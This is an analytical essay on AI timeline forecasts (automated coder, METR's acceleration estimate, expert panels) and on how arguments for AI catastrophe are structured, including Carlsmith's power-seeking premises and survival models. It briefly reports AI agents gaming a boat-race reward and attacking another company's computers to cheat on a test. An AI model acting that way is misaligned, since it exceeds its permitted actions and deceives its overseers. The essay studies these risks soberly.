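The AI Futures Project's milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when it would arrive if only technical limits held back progress. Their earlier model used the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, but nobody knows what length an Automated Coder could handle, or how much the trend will accelerate before then. So they added methods based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on company revenue.

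In the simplest version of the speed-up method, s is how many times faster programmers work with AI, and s − 1 doubles at a steady rate:

time left = doubling time × log₂((s needed − 1) ÷ (s now − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's best guesses were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder. That requires 4.2 doublings, which take 21 months. Changing one guess at a time moves the date as follows:

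| Guess | Arrival of the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's best guesses | May 2028 |
| Current speed-up of 4, from a survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |
| Current speed-up of 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study | May 2029 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Speed-up of 32 needed, as in the group's full model | September 2028 |

The doubling time of 3.5 months comes from surveys in which the speed-up reported by Anthropic's staff rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, after a correction for an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo accepted that staff probably exaggerate, but pointed out that this wouldn't explain the growth unless the exaggeration was growing too. But the surveys weren't quite comparable, because the 1.25 was a median among people chosen for their heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 was a geometric mean from a later survey.

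The revenue method starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on this index, and the best models have been gaining about 15 points a year. Lifland and colleagues expected growth to slow, so they used median rates of five- to sevenfold a year. They then had to guess how much revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder. At sixfold growth, a guess that is ten times too high makes the forecast date 15 months too late.

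Even Anthropic's revenue for next year is hard to extrapolate. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (2026), an investment newsletter, calculated that the company's revenue would be about $82 billion next year if the third quarter's slowdown continued. The slowest of eight growth rates measured from the company's filing would give $193 billion.

For the task-length method, Kokotajlo had most recently assumed a doubling time of four months. He thought an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person a year, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

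Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave "basically the same answer, independently", and took this as some reason to be somewhat more confident. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's post, the speed-up method had a median of October 2027 within the full model and carried half the total weight. The three methods combined gave about December 2027, so the other two together must have given a somewhat later date.

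The fourth check used *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had written about the arrival of superhuman AI. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared its numerical predictions with events and found that progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. With more data, they raised this to about 75%. The scenario began in April 2025 and reached full coding automation at the start of 2027, so stretching its timetable gives

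2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) ÷ 0.75 = 2027.6

or mid-2027. At 60% of the scenario's pace, the date would be early 2028. Kokotajlo called this another interesting convergence and moved his own median one month earlier, to November 2027.

### What the methods share

The three methods do use different data. Unrepresentative METR tasks wouldn't affect a company's sales, so the three dates could have disagreed. Months before the results, a comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* had also named speed-up and revenue as methods to try, which makes it less likely that the group tried many methods and reported only the three that matched.

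But all three dates come from one model. Task length and revenue each set how capable an Automated Coder would have to be, and the growth of the speed-up sets this less directly. The model then calculates when AI will reach that level, using the same assumptions about computing power, research staff and the effect of AI on AI research. For example, if each method put the Automated Coder about 30 index points above today's best models and the model assumed progress of 15 points a year, all three dates would be two years away. If the true rate were 10 points a year, all three would be a year too early but would still agree. Brendan Halstead, a co-author, warned that some of the shared inputs were rough and that nobody had updated them since December.

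The model also uses benchmark scores to link revenue to capability, and benchmarks may overstate what AI can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths implied by benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. At 80% success, the benchmark figures were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take 20 months at Kokotajlo's rate. Naam found the gap was growing, so the delay could be longer.

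Another shared source is the person choosing the parameters. Kokotajlo didn't calculate the dates in his head before making his guesses. The forecasters wrote that they tried not to look at results while choosing, but might still have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Eli Lifland did look at the results of the simple speed-up model first. Kokotajlo also chose five months instead of something nearer 3.5 partly because he respected the opinions of Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, which is a mild form of the deference that Kelvin received.

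The spread in the forecasters' medians suggests that these personal judgements matter a great deal. Using the same model and much the same evidence, Kokotajlo reached a median of November 2027, Halstead January 2029 and Lifland January 2030. In a comment for the AI Futures Project, Lifland guessed that his biggest difference from Kokotajlo outside the model was "vibes-level", meaning they had different intuitions about where progress in coding agents was heading. Such an intuition could influence one person's guesses for all three methods. Outside the group, FutureSearch (2025), which helped with the original *AI 2027* forecast, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the AI Futures forecasters expected.

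The *AI 2027* check isn't independent either. Lifland said in episode *50* of the AXRP podcast (2026) that the scenario's timing was similar to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. The check therefore adjusts an old Kokotajlo forecast for the pace of events. Any pace between 60% and 100% gives a date between January 2027 and early 2028. A very different date was possible, but 2035 would have required a pace of only 18%.

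The agreement therefore justifies a small increase in confidence. Suppose the three dates would come out close together 60% of the time if the shared model is roughly right, and 50% of the time if it is wrong, because an error in the model would shift all three. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, which raises a probability of 50% to about 55%. This fits Kokotajlo's "somewhat more confident", but not treating the three methods as independent.

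### How far past forecasts have moved

The group's earlier revisions also show how much its forecasts depend on the model. In April 2025, Lifland's median for an AI as good as top experts at virtually all mental work was 2031. It moved to 2033 that July, after the group corrected its model and a study found that AI had slowed some programmers down, and to 2035 in November, after the first results from a new model. Changes to the model therefore accounted for at least two years of the four-year shift.

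In early 2026, the revisions went the other way. Over three months, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, and Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028. New AI systems had continued the faster trend in task length, and METR had released an improved version of its tests. But part of Kokotajlo's change came from a new guess about the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, which he lowered from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. On a steady trend, that removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. Adding speed-up and revenue in August, along with other changes, brought both medians forward by roughly another half-year.

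So changes to the model have moved these forecasts about as far as several months of evidence have, and sometimes in the opposite direction. If a new model can move a date by two years, the fact that three dates from the same model agree to within a few months is weak evidence that any of them is accurate.

### The November revision

On 5 November, less than three months after the August update, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7). Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the shared model from August had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by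 then. If METR is right, the model underestimated how quickly AI would speed up AI research, and agreement among methods that all relied on the model couldn't have revealed this.

The group now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without AI ones. In August, Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The November update used a new set of methods:

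| Method | Arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extrapolating AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolating how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolating the research speed-up gained per index point | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | 2027 |
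| The August model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of these dates fall within a year of each other, but the methods again share inputs. The first method in the table is a simplified version of the August model, and two others can use staff reports. The forecasters also named METR's report as the biggest single influence on their new forecasts.

METR's estimate is uncertain. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, and adds that other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, with the same 80% share, AI would be speeding up progress by only 8%. METR concluded that the growth of computing power for training didn't explain the acceleration, but the public report leaves out the detailed evidence.

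Tadepalli suspects in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic also increased the computing power it uses for experiments. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the growth of that computing power would multiply overall progress by 1.24 even if AI helped researchers no more than before. A company has good reason to give more computing power to researchers who have become more productive, so the increase is a plausible rival explanation.

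Tadepalli also doubts the staff reports, which reached a 12-fold speed-up in informal polls. Tadepalli calculates that even with a sevenfold speed-up, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. OpenAI asked its researchers about similar trade-offs, and their answers imply a speed-up of about 1.3-fold. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI's question compared its latest models with GPT-5.2, not with having no AI. Still, the two ways of asking give such different answers that any forecast based on reported speed-ups needs a wide margin of error.

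The same report influenced forecasters outside the group. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people reconsidering their timelines in response to it. If ten forecasters bring their dates forward after reading one report, their agreement is mostly evidence that they found it convincing. If METR's estimate is too high, all ten have probably moved too far.

### Why the expert panel gives later dates

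Between April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as commercially available AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The AI also can't cost more than five times as much as human labour.

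The median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. These dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and both groups gave that a median probability of 80%. Accounting for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen moves the experts' date from 2050 to around 2057, if we interpolate between their published figures for 2050 and 2065.

Kokotajlo's August median for the Automated Coder is about 22 years earlier than the experts' 2050, but coding is a much narrower milestone than AGI. The group's closest equivalent to the panel's AGI is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which must match top experts at virtually all mental tasks, a stricter standard of ability than the panel's. According to a reader's comment on the August post, Kokotajlo's median for it is November 2028, so for him the change of milestone explains only about one of the 22 years.

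It would explain far more for someone who expects AI to master coding soon and other work slowly. Tadepalli notes that people with long timelines often hold this view, because data on many kinds of work is hard to collect. METR's report is about AI research, so it gives them little reason to change their minds about the later steps. The forecasts also had different conditions, since the panel had to allow for regulation and other delays, while the AI Futures Project assumed that only technical limits would slow progress.

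One of the panel's questions mostly avoids the problem of definitions because it uses METR's own measure. The median expert expected AI to succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. In May 2026, METR put the best model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. At Kokotajlo's doubling time of four months, AI would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2026, or in the spring of 2027 if doubling took eight months. The forecasters therefore disagree partly about how fast AI will improve at coding, regardless of the later milestone.

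Forecasting platforms give dates between those two forecasts. In early September, the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, where anyone can submit predictions, was February 2033, according to another comment on the August post. Metaculus's definition of AGI differs from the panel's, so this date can't show which of the two forecasts is closer to the truth.

### Which track records could reveal shared errors

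The best available evidence of shared errors comes from short-range forecasts that can already be checked. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that experts, superforecasters and the public had mostly underestimated the pace of progress. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

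Todd's own forecasts were above average but still underestimated progress, partly because nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress of the previous year would last. Todd therefore often chose figures halfway between the old trend and the new one. If many forecasters did the same, they shared an assumption without copying each other. The agreement between the experts' 2050 and the superforecasters' 2047 should therefore add little to our confidence in either date.

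This record doesn't show that 2050 is too late, because people who underestimate progress on benchmarks may still be right about how long it takes to automate ordinary work. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have had little effect on economic output and employment by now, and under the panel's definition, AGI has to do well in every mainly non-physical occupation.

Unlike the panel, *AI 2027* mostly overestimated the pace of progress, and events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed it predicted. But it also underestimated revenue, predicting $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year. Its errors aren't directly comparable with the panel's, because it forecast the most likely course of events and its authors' median dates were later than those in the scenario.

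The AI Futures Project could test its three methods separately by publishing quarterly predictions of the time horizon, the speed-up and revenue. If all three predictions kept missing in the same direction in the same quarters, their errors would be correlated. At a correlation of 0.7, for example, the three methods would be worth only 1.25 independent ones. A few quarters of data would give at best a rough estimate of the correlation. The Forecasting Research Institute has better data for measuring dependence between people, because it asks the same large panel many questions.

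None of these records can test the guesses about what an Automated Coder requires. Quarterly results could show that the speed-up is doubling every five months, but not whether full automation needs a 20-fold or a 200-fold speed-up. With Kokotajlo's other figures, that difference changes the forecast by 17 months. Separate teams could at least make these guesses without seeing each other's answers or the dates they imply. Agreement between such teams would be stronger evidence than agreement between three methods whose parameters came from one person.

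## Is the argument for AI catastrophe one chain or several routes?

Even if forecasters knew when AI would match human researchers, they would still have to estimate how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. People who estimate this risk disagree about whether a catastrophe requires many things to go wrong or survival requires many things to go right.

Whether there are several routes to a catastrophe is a different question from how many separate arguments there are for expecting one. Suppose a surveyor finds three ways a house could catch fire, each with a 1% chance per year. The total risk is almost 3%, because any one of them is enough. But the three estimates amount to only one argument for expecting a fire, because they are all in doubt if the surveyor is incompetent. If an electrician and an insurer also warned about a fuse box the surveyor had flagged, there would be three arguments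 for expecting a fire by that one route.

EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that in a conjunctive model of risk, a disaster needs all of several conditions, so it can't be more probable than any one of them. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough, so the disaster is at least as probable as each of them. Real disasters can mix the two, for example by needing either A and B together or C alone.

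### Carlsmith's six premises

The standard conjunctive model comes from Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considered AI systems that beat the best humans at some task that brings power, such as science or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. Carlsmith then estimated the probability of six premises about the period up to 2070:

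| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
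| This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called the estimate of about 5% highly unstable. Low and high guesses for the premises' probabilities gave estimates from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%. Modest changes to the probabilities are enough to raise it about that much. Raising the third premise from 40% to 60% and the fifth from 40% to 55% gives 10.6%. Someone who now regards the first two premises as certain would get almost 10% without changing the rest.

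The product is a lower bound, because AI could seize power even if one of the premises is false. For example, developers might build such systems out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add only a percentage point or two for cases like this.

### Does survival need many things to go right?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety, thought 5% was far too low. His *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) used a shorter version of the argument with three premises. Carlsmith had given them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%.

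Soares also objected to the form of the argument, because people who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to give each step a probability near 50%. That makes the probability of catastrophe 1 in 8 for three steps and 1 in 64 for six. Carlsmith had tried to reduce this effect by rewriting the premises as ways to avoid catastrophe, and got a 95% chance of avoiding it. Soares answered that this keeps the same structure, because any one of the six is enough to avoid catastrophe, so someone who gives each a 50% chance will be 98% confident of avoiding it.

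Soares suggested also writing survival as a chain. Humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture that takes the problem seriously. With illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* similarly objects that Carlsmith's framing is about avoiding a catastrophe, when the goal should be to reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely.

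Carlsmith replied that survival doesn't strictly need all three conditions, since humanity might manage with less than 20 years. If humanity always survived when all three held and had a 20% chance otherwise, its overall chance of survival would be 38% instead of 22.5%.

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares, writing as So8res (2022), listed about 15 things that need to go right and put the risk above 90%. For example, researchers need to foresee every lethal problem in time to solve it, and managers need to be able to tell real solutions from fake ones. One commenter objected that the list relies on an unstated premise, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) partly answers this by arguing that any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, could be enough for AI to outperform humans at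 science. So several routes can support a single premise in a chain. But being better at science doesn't guarantee victory over humanity, so the premise the commenter identified still needs its own defence.

Soares accepted that some items on the list can make up for others, and that multiplying their probabilities would make survival look too unlikely, because a civilisation competent enough to solve one problem is more likely to solve the rest. A longer list therefore can't push the chance of survival below the chance that Soares is wrong about humanity's competence. Soares thought such an error was unlikely, partly because the US government had handled COVID badly. The estimate of over 90% therefore depends mainly on this judgement rather than on the number of items.

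### Is the multiple-stage fallacy really a fallacy?

Soares accuses Carlsmith's method of the "multiple-stage fallacy", Eliezer Yudkowsky's term that covers three mistakes. People don't update far enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened, they overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they give every stage a middling probability.

The dispute revived after Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In a review, the blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog put the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe from misaligned AI at 2.6%, based on five estimates: a 90% chance that people would build superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training would fail to align them, a 30% chance that better methods would fail too, a 40% chance that nobody would shut the AI down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that it could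 kill or disempower everyone.

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the supposed fallacy and denied committing it, because each figure was already conditional on the earlier protections having failed. The review added that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply the probabilities of everything an argument depends on.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that people who intend to condition on the earlier stages may still fail to do it properly. In Harms's example, someone considers each of the next hundred years separately and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each. Together, these seemingly cautious estimates imply a 63% chance of catastrophe over the century. So splitting a question into stages can hide a risk when the chain leads to catastrophe, and can just as easily exaggerate it when the chain leads to survival.

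Harms also listed routes that the five stages leave out, including deliberate misuse and a gradual loss of human influence. Bentham's Bulldog had separately estimated the risk from misuse at 8%, three times the figure for misalignment. An estimate that covers only one route can therefore be far below the total risk.

Multiplying conditional probabilities can't itself be a fallacy, because the rule for doing so is a theorem. If the probabilities are right, splitting a step into more stages doesn't change the total. For example, a step with a probability of 40% can become two steps of 80% and 50%. Carlsmith also pointed out that using very few premises can hide how many assumptions an argument needs. A critic who suspects the fallacy should therefore identify a probability that is too low or a route that is missing.

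The number of stages explains little of the disagreement between Soares and Carlsmith. When Soares quickly estimated all six of Carlsmith's premises, the result was 69%, compared with 77% when Soares used three premises. Soares took the difference as a sign of the bias, but it is small compared with the gap between Soares's 77% and Carlsmith's 5%. Carlsmith's figure also hardly changed between the two versions, but this is weaker evidence because Carlsmith had tried to make them consistent.

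### Survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from the ways humanity could survive AI. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research. If extremely powerful AI arrives, its goals could keep it from destroying humanity (alignment), or people could reliably detect and disable dangerous systems (oversight). AI destroys humanity only if all four protections fail. They count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as destruction, and they consider a period of a few thousand years.

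This is a Swiss cheese model, in which each protection is a slice with holes and a disaster gets through only where the holes line up. Cappelen and colleagues calculate the risk for several imaginary people, using the chance that each protection works if the earlier ones have failed:

| | Scientific barriers | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Chance that AI destroys humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
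| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist is nine times as confident in each protection as the pessimist, but arrives at a risk 6,561 times lower. Cappelen and colleagues think that every protection faces serious difficulties, so they consider the strong optimist's figures unreasonable and conclude that the risk is at least 5%. Someone who is 80% sure that barriers or a ban will stop extremely powerful AI must still be more than 75% sure that alignment or oversight would work to put the risk below 5%.

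Although this approach starts from survival, it has the same form as Carlsmith's because several things must still go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, so Soares's objection applies to it too. Anyone who answered 50% four times would get the moderate optimist's 6.25%, and a fifth protection at 50% would halve that figure.

The philosopher Leonard Dung proposed a fifth way to survive, in which many powerful AIs exist and the aligned ones restrain the others. Dung argued that the method gives only an upper bound on the risk, because there may be others that nobody has listed. In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues agreed in principle but doubted that the method overestimates the risk by much. They compared it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by considering illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter. The friend could stay away for some other reason, but probably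 won't. The comparison is too favourable to their view, because people know from experience why guests miss parties, and nobody has any experience of extremely powerful AI.

Carlsmith's method gives a lower bound on the risk of catastrophe because his six premises are together enough for one, but one could also happen without them. This method gives an upper bound because a catastrophe requires all four protections to fail, but may not follow even if they do. The two bounds don't form a range for the risk because they apply to different events. Carlsmith's covers power-seeking AI up to 2070, while the other covers any destruction by AI over thousands of years.

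### The same beliefs in two forms

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 equally likely futures, half are in a careful world and half in a careless one. Extremely powerful AI arrives in 800 of them, 400 in each kind of world. Alignment and oversight each fail 20% of the time in a careful world and 80% of the time in a careless one. Within each kind of world, the two failures are independent, and a catastrophe happens only if both occur.

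| | Careful world | Careless world | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI arrives | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Alignment also fails | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Oversight also fails | 16 | 256 | 272 |

As a chain, the probability of catastrophe is the chance that powerful AI arrives, times the chance that alignment then fails, times the chance that oversight fails as well:

800/1,000 × 400/800 × 272/400 = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.68 = 27.2%

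As a set of routes, it is the chance of a catastrophe in a careful world plus the chance of one in a careless world:

1.6% + 25.6% = 27.2%

Humanity survives in the other 728 futures. In 200 of them powerful AI never arrives, in 400 alignment works, and in 128 oversight works after alignment has failed. All three calculations describe the same 1,000 futures, so they have to agree. Anyone who gets different totals has inconsistent beliefs, though the arithmetic can't show which belief to change. (Adding the routes works because no future belongs to both kinds of world. If misuse and misalignment could both cause a catastrophe in the same future, simple addition would count it twice.)

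The most likely mistake is using the wrong probability in the last step of the chain. Of the 800 futures with powerful AI, 400 remain once alignment has failed. The world is careless in 320 of those, which raises the chance that oversight fails to 68%. Using 50%, the rate at which oversight fails across all 800 futures, gives a total of 20%, which is too low. To avoid this mistake, Carlsmith recommended turning any factor that links the stages into a premise of its own, which here means first asking how likely the world is to be careless.

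The error from treating the protections as independent grows with their number. With four protections like these, each failing half the time, someone who assumed independence would expect all four to fail 6.25% of the time, but the true figure is 20.6%. The first has a 50% chance of failing, the second a 68% chance if the first has failed, the third 76% if the first two have failed, and the fourth 79% if the first three have failed. The moderate optimist's four answers of 50% are therefore reasonable only for someone who would still give the last protection an even chance after seeing the other three fail.

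Cappelen and colleagues call the difficulties facing their four protections structurally independent, but admit that those facing alignment and oversight overlap. AI in strategic conflict with humans would be harder both to align and to control. Other factors may be largely unrelated. Carlsmith saw no obvious reason why the technical difficulty of alignment should depend on when powerful AI arrives or how well institutions respond.

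Correlation has the opposite effect if humanity needs both protections to work. With the same 800 futures, the chance of catastrophe is:

| | Failures unrelated | Failures linked as in the example | Protections always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either protection is enough | 20% | 27% | 40% |
| Humanity needs both | 60% | 53% | 40% |

This is why correlated failures make Soares's list less alarming and the Swiss cheese model more alarming. Whether we need all the protections or just one matters most when their failures are unrelated, and makes no difference if they always fail together.

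### What the form can't settle

Soares's list and the Swiss cheese model can both be right. Most of Soares's requirements concern how one organisation could build aligned AI and use it to protect the world. Alignment may need many things to go right and still be only one of several protections. If so, the requirements are a reason to expect alignment to fail, but a catastrophe would happen only if the other protections failed too. Soares and Carlsmith would still disagree about how good those protections are, and neither form of argument can resolve that disagreement.

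A list of separate routes can also miss how they interact. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes how harms such as disinformation and growing concentration of power could make each other worse until together they cause a catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) similarly considers smaller disruptions that gradually weaken institutions until a modest shock brings them down. If none of these harms could cause a catastrophe alone, someone who estimated the risk of catastrophe from each one separately and added the results would get zero.

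Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reject any single formula that multiplies the same factors for every route. They argue that each step of each route needs its own evidence, and that researchers can't know how much blocking one route reduces the overall risk until they have checked the alternatives. Blocking one route can also make another more likely. According to *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), for example, restricting access to advanced AI may help against some dangers but can worsen the concentration of power.

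The argument's form does affect which outcome is the default. Vredenburgh (2025) notes in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* that most debates start by assuming that humanity will survive, whereas Cappelen and colleagues start by assuming that powerful AI will destroy it. Any future that nobody thought of counts as destruction in the Swiss cheese model, but as survival in Carlsmith's chain unless the estimate includes an allowance for it.

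Writing a chain for each outcome, as Soares advises, helps find these neglected futures. Suppose someone accepts both Carlsmith's 5% for catastrophe and the illustrative 22.5% for the three conditions of survival. If humanity needs all three conditions to survive, the risk is at least 77.5%, far above Carlsmith's figure even with a few points added for other routes. If the conditions are enough for survival but not necessary, about 72% of futures fit neither chain, because some things go right in them and others go wrong. The total risk then depends mostly on how often humanity survives those futures.

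## Do the separate reasons for worrying about AI share assumptions?

Carlsmith and Soares both estimated the risk from AI systems that seek power. People who expect serious harm from AI also point to rapid self-improvement, experiments and incidents, misuse, and expert opinion. If these reasons were independent, together they would make a much stronger case than any one of them. But some are steps in the same argument, and most rely on the same few assumptions.

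### Five reasons for worry

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) sets out the argument from goal-directed systems in three steps to look for gaps in it. First, AI systems more capable than any human will probably pursue goals, because goal-directed systems are useful and because training may produce them by accident. Second, those goals will probably be disastrous for people, because nobody knows how to specify what humans value or how to give an AI a chosen goal. Third, systems with such goals could take control of the future, either suddenly or gradually.

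According to the self-improvement argument, once AI can do AI research, it will help build better AI, which will be even better at that research. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the philosophical arguments, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini explain that this cycle could quickly produce systems far more capable than any human.

In experiments and real incidents, AI systems have done things nobody wanted. Developers rewarded one system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it steered in circles to collect points instead of trying to win. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked another company's computers while looking for a way to cheat on a test.

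Misuse can be dangerous even if the AI has no goals of its own. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could make it easier for a small group to produce biological or chemical weapons. Competition between companies or governments could increase this danger and others by leading developers to neglect safety.

Finally, some leading researchers are worried, and someone who can't judge the arguments may treat their concern as evidence. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner, left Google in 2023 partly to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

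### What the reasons have in common

Four assumptions come up repeatedly: AI will become much more capable than it is now, AI systems will pursue goals over long periods, people will fail to notice or correct what goes wrong, and greater capability will bring power over the rest of the world.

| Pair of reasons | What both depend on |
|---|---|
| Goal-directed systems and self-improvement | AI far more capable than people, with goals that conflict with theirs |
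| Goal-directed systems and incidents | AI that keeps pursuing an unwanted goal without human direction |
| Goal-directed systems and misuse | AI that can do great damage in the physical world, and safeguards that fail |
| Self-improvement and incidents | Further growth in capability, and poor control over what training produces |
| Self-improvement and misuse | Further growth in capability, and competition that discourages developers from slowing down |
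| Incidents and misuse | Safeguards that fail |
| Expert opinion and any of the others | Whatever the experts' own arguments assume |

Self-improvement by itself leads only to very capable AI. For a catastrophe to follow, the AI must also have bad goals, or someone must misuse it. Self-improvement is therefore a reason to believe one step of the other arguments, not a separate argument for catastrophe. Competition has a similar role, because it helps explain why developers might release a system they have reason to think is dangerous.

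The argument from self-improvement also needs its own assumption. In the philosopher David Chalmers's version, the assumption is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI is 10% more capable than the last, AI becomes 2.6 times as capable over ten generations. But if the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before, the total gain stays below 22%, however many generations there are.

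Bales and colleagues think that neither side of this debate has made a fully convincing case, and they question whether intelligence has a scale on which "10% more" is meaningful. Grace adds that a feedback loop can be slow, since technology has long helped to improve technology. METR's November estimate that AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic is evidence that the loop exists, but it doesn't show how far it will go.

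### Which reasons survive if an assumption is false?

If AI stopped becoming more capable, the arguments from goal-directed systems and self-improvement would both fail, since they concern systems much more capable than today's. Some worry about misuse would remain. As Swoboda and colleagues report, researchers showed in 2022 that an AI system for designing medicines could also propose thousands of possible chemical weapons. Incidents would continue, but they would be less likely to grow into catastrophes.

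AI might instead become very capable without pursuing goals over long periods. Grace imagines a system made up of a huge number of fixed responses, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It could tidy a house reliably without searching for new ways to do it. The argument from goal-directed systems fails for machines like this, but people could still misuse them or use them to speed up AI research. The argument also fails if AI has only short-term goals. Someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game has no reason to save money to invest in better chess.

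Greater capability might also give AI systems little extra power. Grace points out that a Stone Age genius had far less power than an average person today, because human power comes mostly from shared knowledge and cooperation. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, so we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat cleverer than one person to match it. People could also refuse to give AI systems money, legal rights or trust. These limits would weaken the argument from goal-directed systems more than the worry about misuse, because a person who misuses AI may already have money, allies and a laboratory.

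The most widely shared assumption is that people will fail to correct problems. Suppose there is a 50% chance that correction fails, and that if it fails, goal-directed AI and misuse each have a separate 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 18%, compared with 19% if the two 10% risks were independent. The shared assumption hardly changes the total, but good evidence that correction works would remove both risks from the estimate.

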